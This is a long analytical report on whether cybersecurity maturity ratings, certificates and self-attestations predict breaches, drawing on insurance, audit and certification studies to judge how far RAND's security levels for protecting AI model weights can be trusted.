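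*Risky Business* (Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest, 2019) studied botnet infections, which can be counted without relying on organisations to report them. A botnet is a network of infected computers that a criminal controls remotely. A security company had infiltrated 120 botnets and could see which internet addresses were communicating with them. The researchers matched those addresses to nearly 37,000 organisations and counted the infections per employee during 2015. They then compared the counts with signs of poor security visible from outside, namely file sharing by staff, faulty encryption settings, invalid certificates and risky services open to the internet.

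Together, the signs explained about 46% of the variation in infection rates among organisations that had any infections. Most of that came from file sharing, which had a correlation of 0.725 with infections (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). No other sign had a correlation above 0.18. Shared files often contain malware, so some of the infections may have come directly from the downloads. Edwards and colleagues think it more likely that "security immaturity" causes both, since a company that doesn't stop staff from sharing films may not notice infected computers either. They didn't measure maturity separately, so this is an interpretation.

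They also calculated that organisations that allow file sharing have 318 times as many infections per employee, other things being equal. That figure compares an organisation that shares no files with one that shares one file per employee, but 90% of the organisations with any sharing had fewer than 0.02 files per employee. At 0.02, their formula gives a ratio of about 12, which is still large.

Dividing by the number of employees might create a false relationship, because universities and telecoms companies have many more machines than staff. The researchers checked this by analysing each industry separately. File sharing was related to infections in every industry, and the other signs only in some. However, uninfected organisations had slightly more encryption errors than infected ones and, among organisations that shared files at all, slightly more sharing per employee. Signs visible from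 outside were therefore better for estimating how bad an infected organisation's problem was than for identifying uninfected organisations. The data came from Bitsight, which sells security ratings based on such signs and employed one of the researchers at the time.

Bitsight also sorts organisations into basic, intermediate and advanced tiers, which is the closest this research comes to a tiered scheme with outcome data. In *Patterns of cybersecurity performance in corporations* (2026), Doś, Flori and colleagues used the tiers to study 1,211 observations of companies in the United States, Europe and China, and found that larger firms tended to have worse ratings. They treated the tier as a measure of performance and didn't test it against later breaches. A fair test would have to use only incidents that happened after Bitsight assigned the rating, because the rating already takes account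 of compromised systems and past incidents and is bound to be related to them.

Past infections are a good basis for a forecast, just as a driver's accident record is for car insurance. But RAND's security levels include no record of past losses, so a laboratory can't infer their accuracy from the success of ratings that do.

### What insurance claims add

An insurance claim usually means that somebody lost money, so it is a more serious outcome than an infected laptop. Insurers and brokers also know which controls a client said it had before the loss. For its 2023 report *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, Marsh McLennan, a large insurance broker and consultancy, matched clients' security questionnaires to US claims from November 2020 to November 2021. It also counted notices of events that led to no insured loss.

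For each control, they divided the chance of a claim or notice at firms without it by the chance at firms with it:

P(claim | no control) / P(claim | control)

A result of 2 means firms without the control were twice as likely to have a claim or notice. A result below 1 means they were less likely to have one.

| Control | Firms that had it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce secure settings on every system | 96% | 5.58 |
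| Management of administrator rights on staff computers | 35% | 2.92 |
| Advanced security software on staff computers | 82% | 2.23 |
| Target of a week to patch high-severity flaws | 24% | 2.19 |
| Phishing tests for staff at least once a year | 89% | 1.76 |
| Target of a week to patch critical flaws | 53% | 1.57 |

The top result depends on very few companies. If the sample had 1,000 companies, only 40 would lack the tools that enforce secure settings, and a few extra claims among them would change the ratio a great deal. A company without a control that 96% of its peers have is probably unusual in other ways too, and because the analysts tested each control alone, the ratio includes the effect of everything else that company does badly.

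The two patching results show the same problem. Critical flaws are more dangerous than high-severity ones, so a firm should gain more by patching them quickly, yet the ratio for critical flaws is lower. This is probably because only a very well-run IT department also aims to fix the less urgent flaws within a week. If so, the ratio of 2.19 for high-severity flaws reflects the quality of the whole department more than the effect of the patches.

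The most surprising results were for multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Firms that required it for administrators had slightly more claims than firms that didn't (a ratio of 0.85), as did firms that required it for access to their most sensitive data (0.84). It seems very unlikely that the requirement itself leads to more claims. Larger firms may be more likely both to require it and to have claims. Firms that used it for administrators, sensitive data and remote access had fewer claims than the rest, with a ratio of 1.44.

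Marsh McLennan repeated the comparison in 2025 with answers from thousands of organisations. The effects it published were much smaller. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) gives three of them:

- Organisations that regularly rehearse their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a material cyber event.
- Each additional 25% of computers with endpoint detection and response, software that watches a machine for signs of an attack, went with a further 10% fall in the likelihood of a breach.
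- Organisations whose multi-factor authentication resists phishing had a 9% lower likelihood of a breach than those with weaker kinds.

If the reductions for endpoint software compound, a firm that extends it from a quarter of its computers to all of them would cut its risk by about 27%. That is useful, but it won't make a vulnerable firm secure. These figures are also only correlations. A rehearsal can't directly prevent a break-in, so some of the 13% must come from other habits of firms that rehearse, or from stopping intrusions before they become claims. The company itself says that planning encourages good security practice elsewhere.

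The 2025 study also found that multi-factor authentication is now so common that having it no longer separates safer firms from riskier ones. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* reports that 90% to 100% of organisations use it. Safer and riskier firms now differ in how strong their authentication is and how many accounts it covers. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) describes similar findings for other controls. For example, endpoint software helped more when it could block attacks as well as report them, and the content of staff training appeared to matter more than its frequency.

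Claims data also have gaps. By 2023 insurers were treating a dozen controls as minimum requirements, and a firm missing any one of them risked having no cover. The weakest firms are therefore largely missing from the data, which probably makes good controls look less valuable than they are. Clients also have a reason to overstate their security, because their answers can affect the price of their insurance. Finally, a claim requires a loss that somebody has noticed, and an intruder who quietly copies a file may never cause one.

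### The Cyber Essentials figures

The most quoted evidence that a security certificate works comes from the UK's Cyber Essentials scheme, which covers firewalls, secure configuration, access control, malware protection and security updates. Organisations complete a self-assessment, which an assessor verifies. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent technical tests. DSIT's evaluation repeats a figure from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the agency behind the scheme, that organisations with the certificate make 80% fewer cyber insurance claims. A year later, NCSC official Anne W wrote in *A decade of Cyber Essentials* (2024) that certified organisations were 92% less likely to claim.

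The 80% figure compares 2022 claims by certified organisations with claims by uncertified ones that held the same insurance policy. That is a better comparison than one with all British businesses, because the policy terms are the same. But it doesn't account for differences between the organisations, which chose whether to apply for certification, and careful ones were probably more likely to do so. If careful firms made a claim in 1% of years and careless firms in 5%, and all the careful firms but none of the careless ones got certified, certified firms would have 80% fewer claims even if the certificate had no effect.

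The 92% figure may also partly reflect how firms got their insurance. It comes from the provider of a policy that organisations receive free with their certificate. Organisations that get cover free may be more likely to forget about it, or not to bother claiming for a small loss, than those that chose to buy it. Certified firms would then make fewer claims even if they had just as many incidents. The free cover is also limited to UK organisations with an annual turnover below £20 million that certify the whole organisation, according to the accountancy body ICAEW's *How do you become cyber certified*. A frontier AI company's turnover is far above that limit.

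DSIT's evaluators surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never had one. Most holders (82%) were confident the controls protected them against common threats. But the uncertified organisations were about as confident in their understanding of security, and the evaluators concluded that overconfidence was likely. Holders also thought they would probably have put the controls in place without the scheme. If they are right, the controls could account for the lower claims, with the certificate itself contributing little.

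The evaluation also cites research in which the five controls mitigated 99% of vulnerabilities that attackers could reach from the internet. Woods and Seymour describe a later study by the same lead researcher that produced a similar figure. The team described four imaginary companies, drew 200 vulnerabilities at random from a list of 10,000 and found that 137 could affect the companies. The controls fully or partly mitigated 98.5% of those. The team assumed that the companies installed patches on time, which many real companies don't. They also counted all vulnerabilities equally, although attackers choose the ones that work best for the effort, and only about 5% of known vulnerabilities are ever exploited.

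The claims figures probably reflect some real protection, because the controls block common methods of attack and a gap of 80% or more is large. But how much of that gap the certificate caused is unknown. The published figures also don't separate the basic level from Plus, so they can't show whether the higher tier, which adds independent testing, predicts losses any better. Every certificate also depends on what assessors actually verify.

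### An attempt to isolate cause and effect

Gandal and colleagues tried to account for the fact that firms invest in security after an attack, using a survey in which Israeli firms described both their defences and their incidents. In the working-paper version of the study, they wrote that they knew of no econometric evidence that investing in security reduces the likelihood of an incident.

Gandal and colleagues relied on an instrumental variable, which is something that affects how many precautions a firm takes but has no other influence on its incidents. For example, a regulator might pick half the firms in an industry by lottery and order them to improve their security. If those firms then had fewer incidents than the rest, past attacks couldn't be the reason, because the firms were chosen at random. Gandal and colleagues instead took their variable from survey questions about a government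 cybersecurity directive, reasoning that the directive would push some firms to take precautions they might not otherwise have taken.

Woods and Seymour report that six fairly easy controls together reduced the share of firms that suffered an attack in the past year from 80% to 42%. The controls were a strong password policy, prompt updates, two-factor authentication, endpoint detection and response, no unsupported software, and encryption of data and email.

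That is a reduction of nearly half, well short of the 80% or 92% claimed for Cyber Essentials, although the outcomes differ. It is probably the best estimate here of what basic controls do, but the directive wasn't assigned at random. The comparison would be biased if officials aimed it at firms that attackers already favoured, or if careful managers were more likely to know about it. Firms also reported their own attacks, and one of the six controls is intrusion-detection software, so protected firms may have noticed more attacks. In that case, the true benefit is larger than the survey shows.

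### Single controls compared with total scores

The studies don't all test the same kind of thing, so their results can't simply be averaged. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (Le, 2026) reviews 151 works and does not calculate a combined effect because their outcome measures were too different.

| Study | What it tests | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | A total score from 258 outside features | Publicly reported incidents |
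| Edwards and colleagues | Outside signs, singly and combined | Botnet infections |
| Marsh McLennan, 2023 and 2025 | Mostly single controls | Insurance claims and notices |
| Cyber Essentials figures | One pass mark for five groups of controls | Insurance claims |
| Gandal and colleagues | A set of six controls | Attacks that firms reported |

Cyber Essentials comes closest to a tier, but its insurance claims figures only compare organisations that passed with organisations that didn't. In a maturity model such as the five-level scale for US federal agencies, each step up is supposed to be an improvement, but none of these studies tests whether it is.

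Total scores generally predict better than single measurements. Woods and Seymour describe a study in which Bitsight and Marsh compared outside ratings with claims from late 2018 to mid-2021. Bitsight's overall score was the best predictor, followed by the speed of patching. Network settings predicted very little when tested individually. But in a similar study with another rating company, SecurityScorecard, a narrower score for the security of software and staff computers did best. Both studies involved rating companies, which had an interest in their own scores performing well.

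It makes sense that a total score would track breaches better than any single sign, because one expired certificate may be an accident, but twenty different lapses suggest that nobody is looking after the network. But a total can hide a serious gap. Criminals trying thousands of companies may move on without finding it, while an attacker who wants one company's data will keep looking. A high score is therefore less reassuring for model weights than for an ordinary firm's data.

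Among single measures, Woods and Seymour found the most consistent results for reducing the number of systems and services attackers can reach, and for patching quickly. Both are ongoing work rather than products a company can buy. Claim rates also varied with the software companies used. At one insurer, clients running software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim. At another, 0.19% of firms that ran their own Microsoft email servers made a claim, compared with 0.07% of firms on Google's cloud email. A grade based on whether a company "has email security" would not reflect that difference.

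How well an organisation applies a control seems to matter more than whether it has the control. Multi-factor authentication is again the clearest example. In a Microsoft study, it cut an individual account's risk of takeover by 99%, but in Marsh McLennan's 2023 comparison of whole firms, it had the smallest effect of the 11 controls that Woods and Seymour list. A firm that requires it for 95% of accounts can still be breached through the other 5%. The firms in the Marsh data may also have faced more capable attackers. And Microsoft was studying its own product, so it had a reason to publish a favourable result.

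A control can also be a sign of other good security practices. In one set of ransomware cases, 69% of victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, against 81% of those without it. A second login step doesn't help a company restore its files. Woods and Seymour suggest that firms with multi-factor authentication are more mature in general and therefore recover better. This explanation supports the idea of maturity, because it implies that good practices occur together and that their combined effect shows up in outcomes. It also implies that a laboratory can't expect the full benefit from adopting the listed control without the habits that usually accompany it.

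RAND's benchmarks are lists of controls, so a checklist based on them also doesn't record how fully a laboratory applies each control. Two laboratories can both tick off rapid software updates, even if one updates every machine quickly and the other only most of them. The studies of ordinary firms suggest that this difference could matter more than several extra controls. An assessor would therefore learn more from measures of coverage and speed, such as the share of machines patched within a week, than from a yes or no.

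Outside ratings are also of limited use here because researchers can usually measure only internet-facing servers. They can't see how many employees are able to copy a file, or whether the file sits on an isolated network. Limits on who can copy files and network isolation distinguish SL3 and SL4 from the lower levels, and there is almost no statistical evidence about these controls.

### Which attackers the findings cover

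Most of the attackers in these studies were looking for any vulnerable organisation. They defaced websites, spread malware or demanded ransoms. DSIT describes Cyber Essentials as protection against common internet attacks by people who may have limited technical skill and use readily available tools. In RAND's terms, most of the attacks in these studies were probably OC1 or OC2 operations, even when a capable gang ran them.

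The findings therefore apply mainly to SL1 and SL2. They provide some evidence about SL3 protection against criminal syndicates, but little about the insiders that an SL3 system should also stop. They don't support any estimate for SL4 or SL5, because targeted operations by states are too rare in the data and victims often don't know about them.

Basic controls may still help against better attackers. Before the UK launched Cyber Essentials, government specialists investigated attacks on several large organisations. They judged that a capable actor was behind each attack, but that the techniques were not cutting-edge and that at least one of the scheme's five controls would have stopped the attack from progressing. This is a good reason for a laboratory to adopt basic controls, though those actors could have tried more advanced techniques if the simpler ones had failed.

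In a study of Google accounts, multi-factor authentication that used the account holder's own device prevented 94% of phishing attacks but only 76% of targeted attacks, so the share that got through was four times as high for targeted attacks. Estimating a laboratory's risk from the claims of ordinary companies would require a similar adjustment for every control, and for attackers much more capable than most of those in the Google data.

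## Whether certificates and attested levels match the security in place

Organisations that rate their own security often claim more than an auditor can confirm. Outside assessors catch many of these false claims, but they examine only a defined set of systems on particular dates. Studies that compare attestations with later breaches find weak relationships that differ by type of breach. These findings matter for RAND's security levels because a laboratory can assign itself a level.

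### Australian agencies and the Essential Eight

The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) checks what federal bodies report about their security. Since 2013 the government has required departments and many agencies to implement four of the Essential Eight controls, known as the Top Four. Only 24% of the departments and agencies in ANAO's performance audits since 2014 had done so, according to InnovationAus' *Govt fails to meet own cyber standards*.

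That figure measures poor security, not exaggeration. An agency that admits to the lowest grade has not overstated anything, so a fair measure of bias counts only the agencies that claimed to meet the requirement. The federal audits include very few of these:

- In ANAO's *Cyber Resilience*, an audit from 2017–18, two of three entities had reported their compliance accurately and one had not.
- In 2020, only one of 18 large departments and agencies had fully implemented all eight controls. Some of the others had wrongly graded themselves as "managing", according to iTnews' *Fed govt cyber resilience unchanged since last year*.
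- In a later audit of 19 entities, two claimed the "managing" grade and both could prove it, as iTnews' *Cyber basics still beyond fed gov as Essential Eight mandate looms* reports.

The drop from one wrong claim in three to none in two could easily be luck rather than progress. Even if the error rate had stayed at one in three, two claims picked at random would both be right 44% of the time.

The results were worse in the state of New South Wales. In 2021 its auditor-general examined nine agencies and found that all of them had overstated their maturity on at least one of 20 mandatory requirements. Seven couldn't produce evidence for their Essential Eight ratings. None had all eight controls at even Level One, according to FST Media. The state's cybersecurity office was supposed to start auditing these self-assessments in 2020–21 but had not yet audited any, according to iTnews' *Cyber Security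 NSW takes maturity assessments at face value*. Federal agencies knew that ANAO might ask for evidence, which may be why their later claims held up better, although the two groups also differ in other ways.

Some of the overstatement came from the scale itself. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) removed Level Zero from the Essential Eight in 2019 and restored it in 2021, so for two years an agency that failed Level One had no lower level to report. The Australian National Audit Office warned in its 2017–18 audit that shortcomings in the maturity model could lead agencies to overstate their compliance unintentionally. Comparing two ratings therefore requires knowing which version of the scheme each one used.

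Most agencies still don't claim to meet the required standard, which is now Level Two. ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2026) reports that 22% of government entities reached it overall, up from the previous year. The figure comes from entities' own survey answers, so the true share may be lower. Controls can also remain weak after a serious incident. The department that runs the Australian parliament's network suffered a high-profile attack in 2019, yet ANAO later found seven of its eight controls below the required standard, according to IDM's *Parliament House Falls Short on Essential Eight*.

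### American defence contractors and their scores

US defence contractors that handle sensitive unclassified information must meet the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, which RAND includes in its SL3 benchmark. For years the Pentagon mostly relied on contractors' own assurances that they complied. In 2019 its inspector general found that contractors did not consistently implement the requirements, and the following year the Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, describes this history in *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026).

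In *Reality check* (2019), Sera-Brynn, a company that sells such assessments, reported on about 50 contractors its staff had examined after the December 2017 deadline for full compliance. None complied fully. On average, they had implemented 39% of the requirements and partly implemented another 30%. Sera-Brynn thought these figures were probably optimistic because the contractors had sought help. It didn't record what the contractors had previously claimed, so the 61% shortfall does not measure overstatement.

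The report shows how an honest contractor can get its own rating wrong. Many contractors thought a requirement about "mobile code", meaning small programs that a computer downloads and runs, was about mobile phones. Many also misread the word "local" in the authentication requirement, so they applied multi-factor authentication only to people working remotely. Overall, 91% of the contractors failed that requirement.

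Sera-Brynn also argued that compliance prevents breaches, since multi-factor authentication would probably have stopped 36% of the incidents it had investigated. That may well be true, but the breached firms' lack of multi-factor authentication is weak evidence for it, because if nine in ten contractors lacked multi-factor authentication, most unbreached ones did too.

Contractors now report a score between −203 and 110. They start at 110 and subtract one, three or five points for each unmet requirement. The contract rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) assigns Low confidence to a score that a contractor calculates for itself. Confidence is Medium if government assessors review the contractor's documents, and High if they also check the systems.

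Most of those assessors work for the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC). The department keeps the scores in a database that the public can't see, so outsiders can't calculate how far contractors' own scores exceed DIBCAC's on average. That gap would be the most useful number for judging self-assessed levels.

The best public evidence on individual scores comes from lawsuits. MORSECORP, a defence contractor, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its real score was −142, which is 246 points lower on a 313-point scale. The company did not correct its entry until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena, and it paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the case. Prosecutors pursue the worst examples they can find, so this case does not show how wrong scores usually are.

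Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026) describes a survey of 302 contractors conducted for CyberSheath, which sells compliance services. The average score rose from 33 in 2025 to 51, while the share of contractors who were extremely or very confident in their own score fell from 89% to 65%. A contractor with a score of 51 still fails at least 12 of the 110 requirements. The drop in confidence may be a good sign, because contractors surveyed in May 2026 still expected outside audits to begin in November, and some may have checked their evidence properly for the first time.

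The Pentagon suspended those audits in July. Over half of the contractors and others who responded to its request for comments supported the pause, according to SC Media, and many complained about the burden on small firms. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that in late October the reform task force outlined short- and medium-term changes. For now, most contractors' claims are self-assessments again. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) warns clients that a contractor that knowingly submits a false score can still face a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money it paid because of a false statement. Such lawsuits do little about honest mistakes in self-assessments.

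### Audited attestations and later breaches

The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 makes it possible to compare self-ratings with outside ratings on a large scale. Managers of listed companies must state whether their internal controls over financial reporting are effective, and an outside auditor gives a separate opinion. These controls include those on the computer systems that hold a company's accounts.

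Managers at companies that failed audits of their controls had been far too optimistic. *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (Westland, 2018) cites earlier research which found that 90% of these companies had told investors in the same period that their controls worked. The figure applies only to companies that failed the audit, and most companies passed.

Westland then tested whether the ratings predicted breaches. The data covered 3,398 companies on the two main US stock exchanges and 213 publicly reported breaches at 184 of them, from 2005 to 2015. Westland reports that auditors had rejected the company's controls in every case of payment-card fraud and in about 33% of insider breaches. They had approved the controls in 88% of breaches involving portable devices such as laptops.

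Those percentages warrant great caution. They are not counts of companies but match the coefficients in Westland's regressions (−0.995, −0.32 and 0.88), which estimate how the chance of each type of breach changes with the auditor's opinion. Only the card-fraud result is statistically significant, and the data include just 12 such cases. Managers' own ratings had an almost equal and opposite effect on card fraud, so the two effects nearly cancel out if both the managers and the auditor approved a company's controls.

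Hacking and malware were the largest group, with 106 breaches. The ratings explained about 4% of the variation within this group, and none of the effects was significant.

Westland also estimates that a negative audit opinion makes breaches about 8.5% more frequent. The model explains less than 1% of the variation in the time between breaches, and the estimate could easily be due to chance. In the regression, breaches came slightly sooner at companies whose auditors had approved the controls, but the summary table reverses the sign. The study is therefore good evidence that managers overrate their controls, but almost no evidence that a clean audit predicts fewer hacks. This is not very surprising, since the auditors were checking whether the accounts could be trusted.

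Hospital studies are more relevant because hospitals' attestations cover data protection. In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) studied more than 5,000 US hospitals and 938 breaches from 2005 to 2013. They distinguished substantive adopters, which build security into daily work, from symbolic adopters, which buy it mainly to look legitimate. More security technology did not by itself reduce breaches. It helped more at substantive adopters, and the benefits took time to appear.

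The researchers used a statistical model to sort hospitals into the two groups by breach history and by traits such as size, age and whether the hospital taught medical students. They did not visit hospitals to see who used the technology properly, so "symbolic" is an interpretation of the smaller, older, for-profit and non-teaching hospitals in one group. Those hospitals may also have had fewer security staff or older equipment. Either way, two hospitals that listed the same products had different risks.

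From 2011, the US government paid hospitals that attested to "meaningful use" of electronic health records, which included reviewing their security risks. Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, matched hospitals that attested with similar ones that had not, then compared how breaches changed in each group. This design controls for lasting differences between the groups, so it is stronger than a simple comparison of certified and uncertified organisations.

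| Type of breach | Sarbanes-Oxley audit opinions | Hospitals' meaningful-use attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Attack from outside | No reliable relationship | Fewer at first, with no further improvement the next year |
| Malicious insider | No reliable relationship | No relationship found |
| Accident by staff | No reliable relationship | More at first, fewer later |

The early rise in accidents may only mean that hospitals had become better at noticing them. Neither study found that an attestation predicted fewer malicious insider breaches, and this finding matters more than the rise in accidents for claims of SL3 and above. Such breaches are rare, so the studies could have missed a modest benefit.

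### How quickly a payment-card certificate goes out of date

Businesses that handle card payments must follow the PCI DSS security standard, and the largest hire an outside assessor every year. Several passed their assessments shortly before or during a major breach. The retailer Target passed in September 2013, and thieves took about 40 million card numbers from it that November and December. The payment processor Heartland passed in April 2008 and disclosed a larger theft in January 2009.

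The card industry usually responds that such firms had stopped complying by the time of the breach. A senior Visa executive said in 2009 that no breached firm had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. But investigators examine a firm much more closely after a theft than an assessor does in a routine visit, and they can nearly always find a missing update or forgotten server. Many firms that hadn't lost any data would probably fail the same scrutiny.

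The defence that breached firms lapsed after certification doesn't explain every case either. The supermarket chain Hannaford received its certification in February 2008, a day after learning of an intrusion that had lasted about two months. The attackers were already inside during the assessment, so a later lapse can't explain the breach.

If the defence is true, it also concedes that a certificate goes out of date quickly. Verizon, which assesses card-handling firms and investigates breaches, reported in 2015 that only 29% were still fully compliant less than a year after passing. Suppose firms lapse at a steady rate and none recovers before its next assessment. If 29% still comply after one year, the share after *t* years is:

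0.29^*t*

Half the firms would have lapsed in less than seven months. A one-year certificate checked on a random day would have a 57% chance of still being accurate, compared with 26% for a three-year certificate. CMMC certificates last three years, although contractors also have to confirm every year that they still comply.

These figures are rough, and a lapse is often less serious than it sounds. A firm can fail a standard with hundreds of tests because of one overdue review, while the defences that matter still work. But a laboratory changes its systems much more often than a shop changes its tills. It may add a computing cluster or give another research team access to the weights within weeks of an assessment. A level that an assessor confirmed in January may therefore be a poor guide to the same model's security in October, and anyone relying on it should ask what has changed.

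### Flaws in certified products

The higher security levels also depend on certified products, such as the chips in login keys and the devices that store encryption keys. Evaluators examine these products much more thoroughly than an auditor can examine a whole company, so certification should be most reliable for them.

*sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2024) used software to analyse tens of thousands of documents from Common Criteria and FIPS 140 certifications, and matched the certified products to known vulnerabilities listed in the US government's database. Some certification requirements were associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities on average, which suggests that parts of the process are useful. But researchers had still found critical flaws in products with high assurance levels.

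A comparison like this can't show how much safety a higher level adds, because Common Criteria levels depend heavily on the kind of product. Smart cards often have high levels, while large, complicated software usually has lower ones and contains more flaws regardless of its certificate. Few people have the equipment to examine a smart card, so its flaws may also take longer to reach the database.

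In 2017 Nemec, Sys and colleagues described ROCA, a weakness in how some chips made by Infineon generated encryption keys. The keys were much less random than they should have been, so an attacker could work out some private keys from the public ones. The chips had passed both Common Criteria and FIPS 140 evaluations despite this flaw. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 national identity cards.

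In 2024, Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, an attack that let a thief with physical access to certain devices recover a secret key by measuring the chip while it worked. The affected products included older versions of the YubiKey 5, a widely used hardware login key. According to Roche, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels.

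The 80 evaluations were not statistically independent. If they had been, and each had a 5% chance of noticing a flaw, the chance that all of them would miss it would be under 2%. But evaluators of products that share a software library tend to use similar methods and may rely on earlier results for the shared part, so 80 passes may be little stronger evidence of safety than a handful.

Hardware keys are still far better than passwords. To use EUCLEAK, an attacker had to get hold of the victim's key and open it, which took specialist equipment and considerable skill. That rules out nearly all ordinary criminals, but not an intelligence service that can enter a hotel room. A hardware key can therefore be good evidence for SL2 but weak evidence for SL4.

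Sometimes the flaw lies outside the part that evaluators tested. In 2010 the German company SySS unlocked several encrypted USB drives whose encryption modules had passed FIPS 140-2 at Level 2. The encryption worked, but the software that checked the user's password always sent the drive the same unlocking signal. Although the flaw exposed users' files, NIST's initial view was that it lay in this software and not in the module NIST had certified.

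Certification can delay a repair. A FIPS 140 certificate covers particular versions of a module, so a corrected version may have to wait for certification. Until then, a laboratory has to choose between the certified module with a known flaw and the corrected one, which is safer but has no certificate. If it installs the corrected module, its security improves even though it can no longer claim that the module is certified.

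### Confidential computing when the attacker can reach the server

Confidential computing, part of RAND's SL4 benchmark, is meant to keep the weights secret even from the people who run the server. The processor can issue an attestation, a signed statement that it is genuine and running the approved software. The owner checks the attestation before sending the weights.

In 2025 several groups of academics broke these protections on hardware from the leading manufacturers. Battering RAM used equipment that cost about $50, and TEE.fail used equipment that cost under $1,000. Both attacks required physical access to the server. TEE.fail also extracted keys that processors use to sign attestations, so an attacker could make an unprotected machine look protected. A laboratory that relied on the attestation would then see a valid signature and send its weights to the unprotected machine.

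Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to stop attacks of this kind, which is fair. Confidential computing can still help against attackers who break in over a network, but an SL4 system has to stop intelligence agencies, which can recruit a data-centre technician or tamper with a server before delivery.

The strength of confidential computing depends partly on the guards, locks and staff around it. If one dishonest technician can get past the locked door and attack the processor behind it, the door and the processor shouldn't count as two of the independent layers SL4 needs. A laboratory that rents its servers also has to trust the cloud company's physical security. An assessor should count confidential computing as strong protection only after checking who has physical access to the machines.

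### What happens when a grade becomes a target

Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Suppose an assessor asks 100 companies whether they have a written policy for fast software updates. Fifty do, and 40 of those update quickly, so the policy is a good sign. Then customers start to demand a policy. Now 90 companies have one, but only 45 of them update quickly. Security has improved a little, but among companies with a policy, the share that update quickly has fallen from 80% to 50%.

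Companies can also pass without lying by tidying up their systems just before the assessment, leaving the messiest ones outside its scope or hiring the least demanding assessor. For model weights, scope probably matters most. A laboratory could secure its customer-facing servers to a high standard but keep another copy of the weights on a research system that nobody assessed.

Sarbanes-Oxley audits may show this decay. Auditors gave adverse opinions on 16.9% of companies in 2004, 10.3% in 2005 and about 2% by 2009. Westland suggests that either controls improved or companies learned how to convince their auditors. Both probably happened, and the pass rate alone can't show how much each contributed. But passing in 2009 distinguished a company from far fewer of its peers than passing in 2004 did.

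Laboratories would face the same pressure to exaggerate their security levels if more depended on them. A laboratory that uses SL3 only for planning gains nothing by exaggerating, but one that can't train or release a model until it reaches SL3 could gain a great deal of money from a generous reading of the benchmark. RAND's benchmarks leave room for such readings because many of the requirements are a matter of degree. Defence contractors misread a published standard with detailed guidance, and RAND's lists have much less.

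### What an outside assessor adds

Independent assessment helps mainly by removing false claims. Suppose 20 of 100 systems meet a level and say so, while 10% of the other 80 falsely claim to meet it. Eight of the 28 claims, or 29%, would then be false. Research cited by Westland found that Sarbanes-Oxley auditors detect about three-quarters of the control problems that companies haven't fixed. If assessors caught the same share of these false claims and accepted all the true ones, two of the remaining 22 claims, or 9%, would be false.

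Assessors may do worse than that if the company they assess is also their customer. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested this with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random group of factories, auditors were instead assigned by lottery and paid from a central fund, and a second team checked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. Pollution is easier to measure than security, but security assessors paid by the companies they assess have the same conflict of interest.

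The assessors also need to be checked. In January 2025 the DoD Inspector General found that the department had no process to verify that the outside firms approved for CMMC assessments met all the requirements for that work. GAO found that the department had also not documented how it would handle a shortage of assessors. A shortage could lead to rushed visits or long delays, either of which would make certificates less accurate.

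Even an honest and competent assessor can't predict from a list of controls whether the weights will stay protected. Assessors can confirm that 20 people have permission to copy the weights, but not that all 20 would refuse a bribe. They can check a chip's certificate, but they are no more likely than the chip's evaluators to find an unknown flaw in the chip.

A laboratory could still make its claims much easier to judge by adopting the Pentagon's confidence labels. For example, it could replace "SL3" with "SL3, self-assessed, low confidence" or "SL3, tested by an outside firm in March, high confidence". The label should also list the copies of the weights the assessment covered and expire after a major change to the systems that hold them.

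## What simulated attacks find at organisations rated as mature

Simulated attackers have taken over the main networks of large, well-defended organisations, including one that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, described as mature. They had more trouble with the few systems those organisations kept separate from everything else. Only a few exercises are public, and hardly any involve an organisation with a known maturity tier, so they are better evidence of which defences hold than of whether a tier predicts resistance to attack.

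### How a red-team exercise runs

An auditor works through a list of requirements, and a vulnerability scan uses software to check each machine for known flaws. A red team tries to reach something valuable, and can combine weaknesses that look minor on their own. For example, a scan may rate an old password on a forgotten server as a small problem, but a red team may discover that it also opens the server that manages every laptop.

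The organisation and the testers first agree on an objective, the dates and anything off limits. A few employees, called trusted agents, know about the exercise, but the people who defend the network usually don't. The testers research the organisation, then try to get in and reach the objective without being noticed. CISA's standard exercises have a second phase, in which the testers deliberately make their activity easier to detect to see whether anybody reacts. The testers then report what they reached, what stopped them and what to fix.

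A simulated attack measures both how far an attacker gets and how soon somebody notices. For model weights, noticing helps only if the defenders can act before the attacker finishes copying them.

### Three exercises by CISA

The most direct test of a "mature" organisation was a three-month simulated attack that CISA ran in 2022 on a large US infrastructure operator, at the operator's request (CISA, 2023). The team found nothing easy to exploit on more than three million internet addresses and couldn't crack any of the 610 service-account passwords it tried. But two of the first seven people it targeted with tailored emails gave it access. From there it took over a domain controller, the server that controls who may log in to what, and moved between sites.

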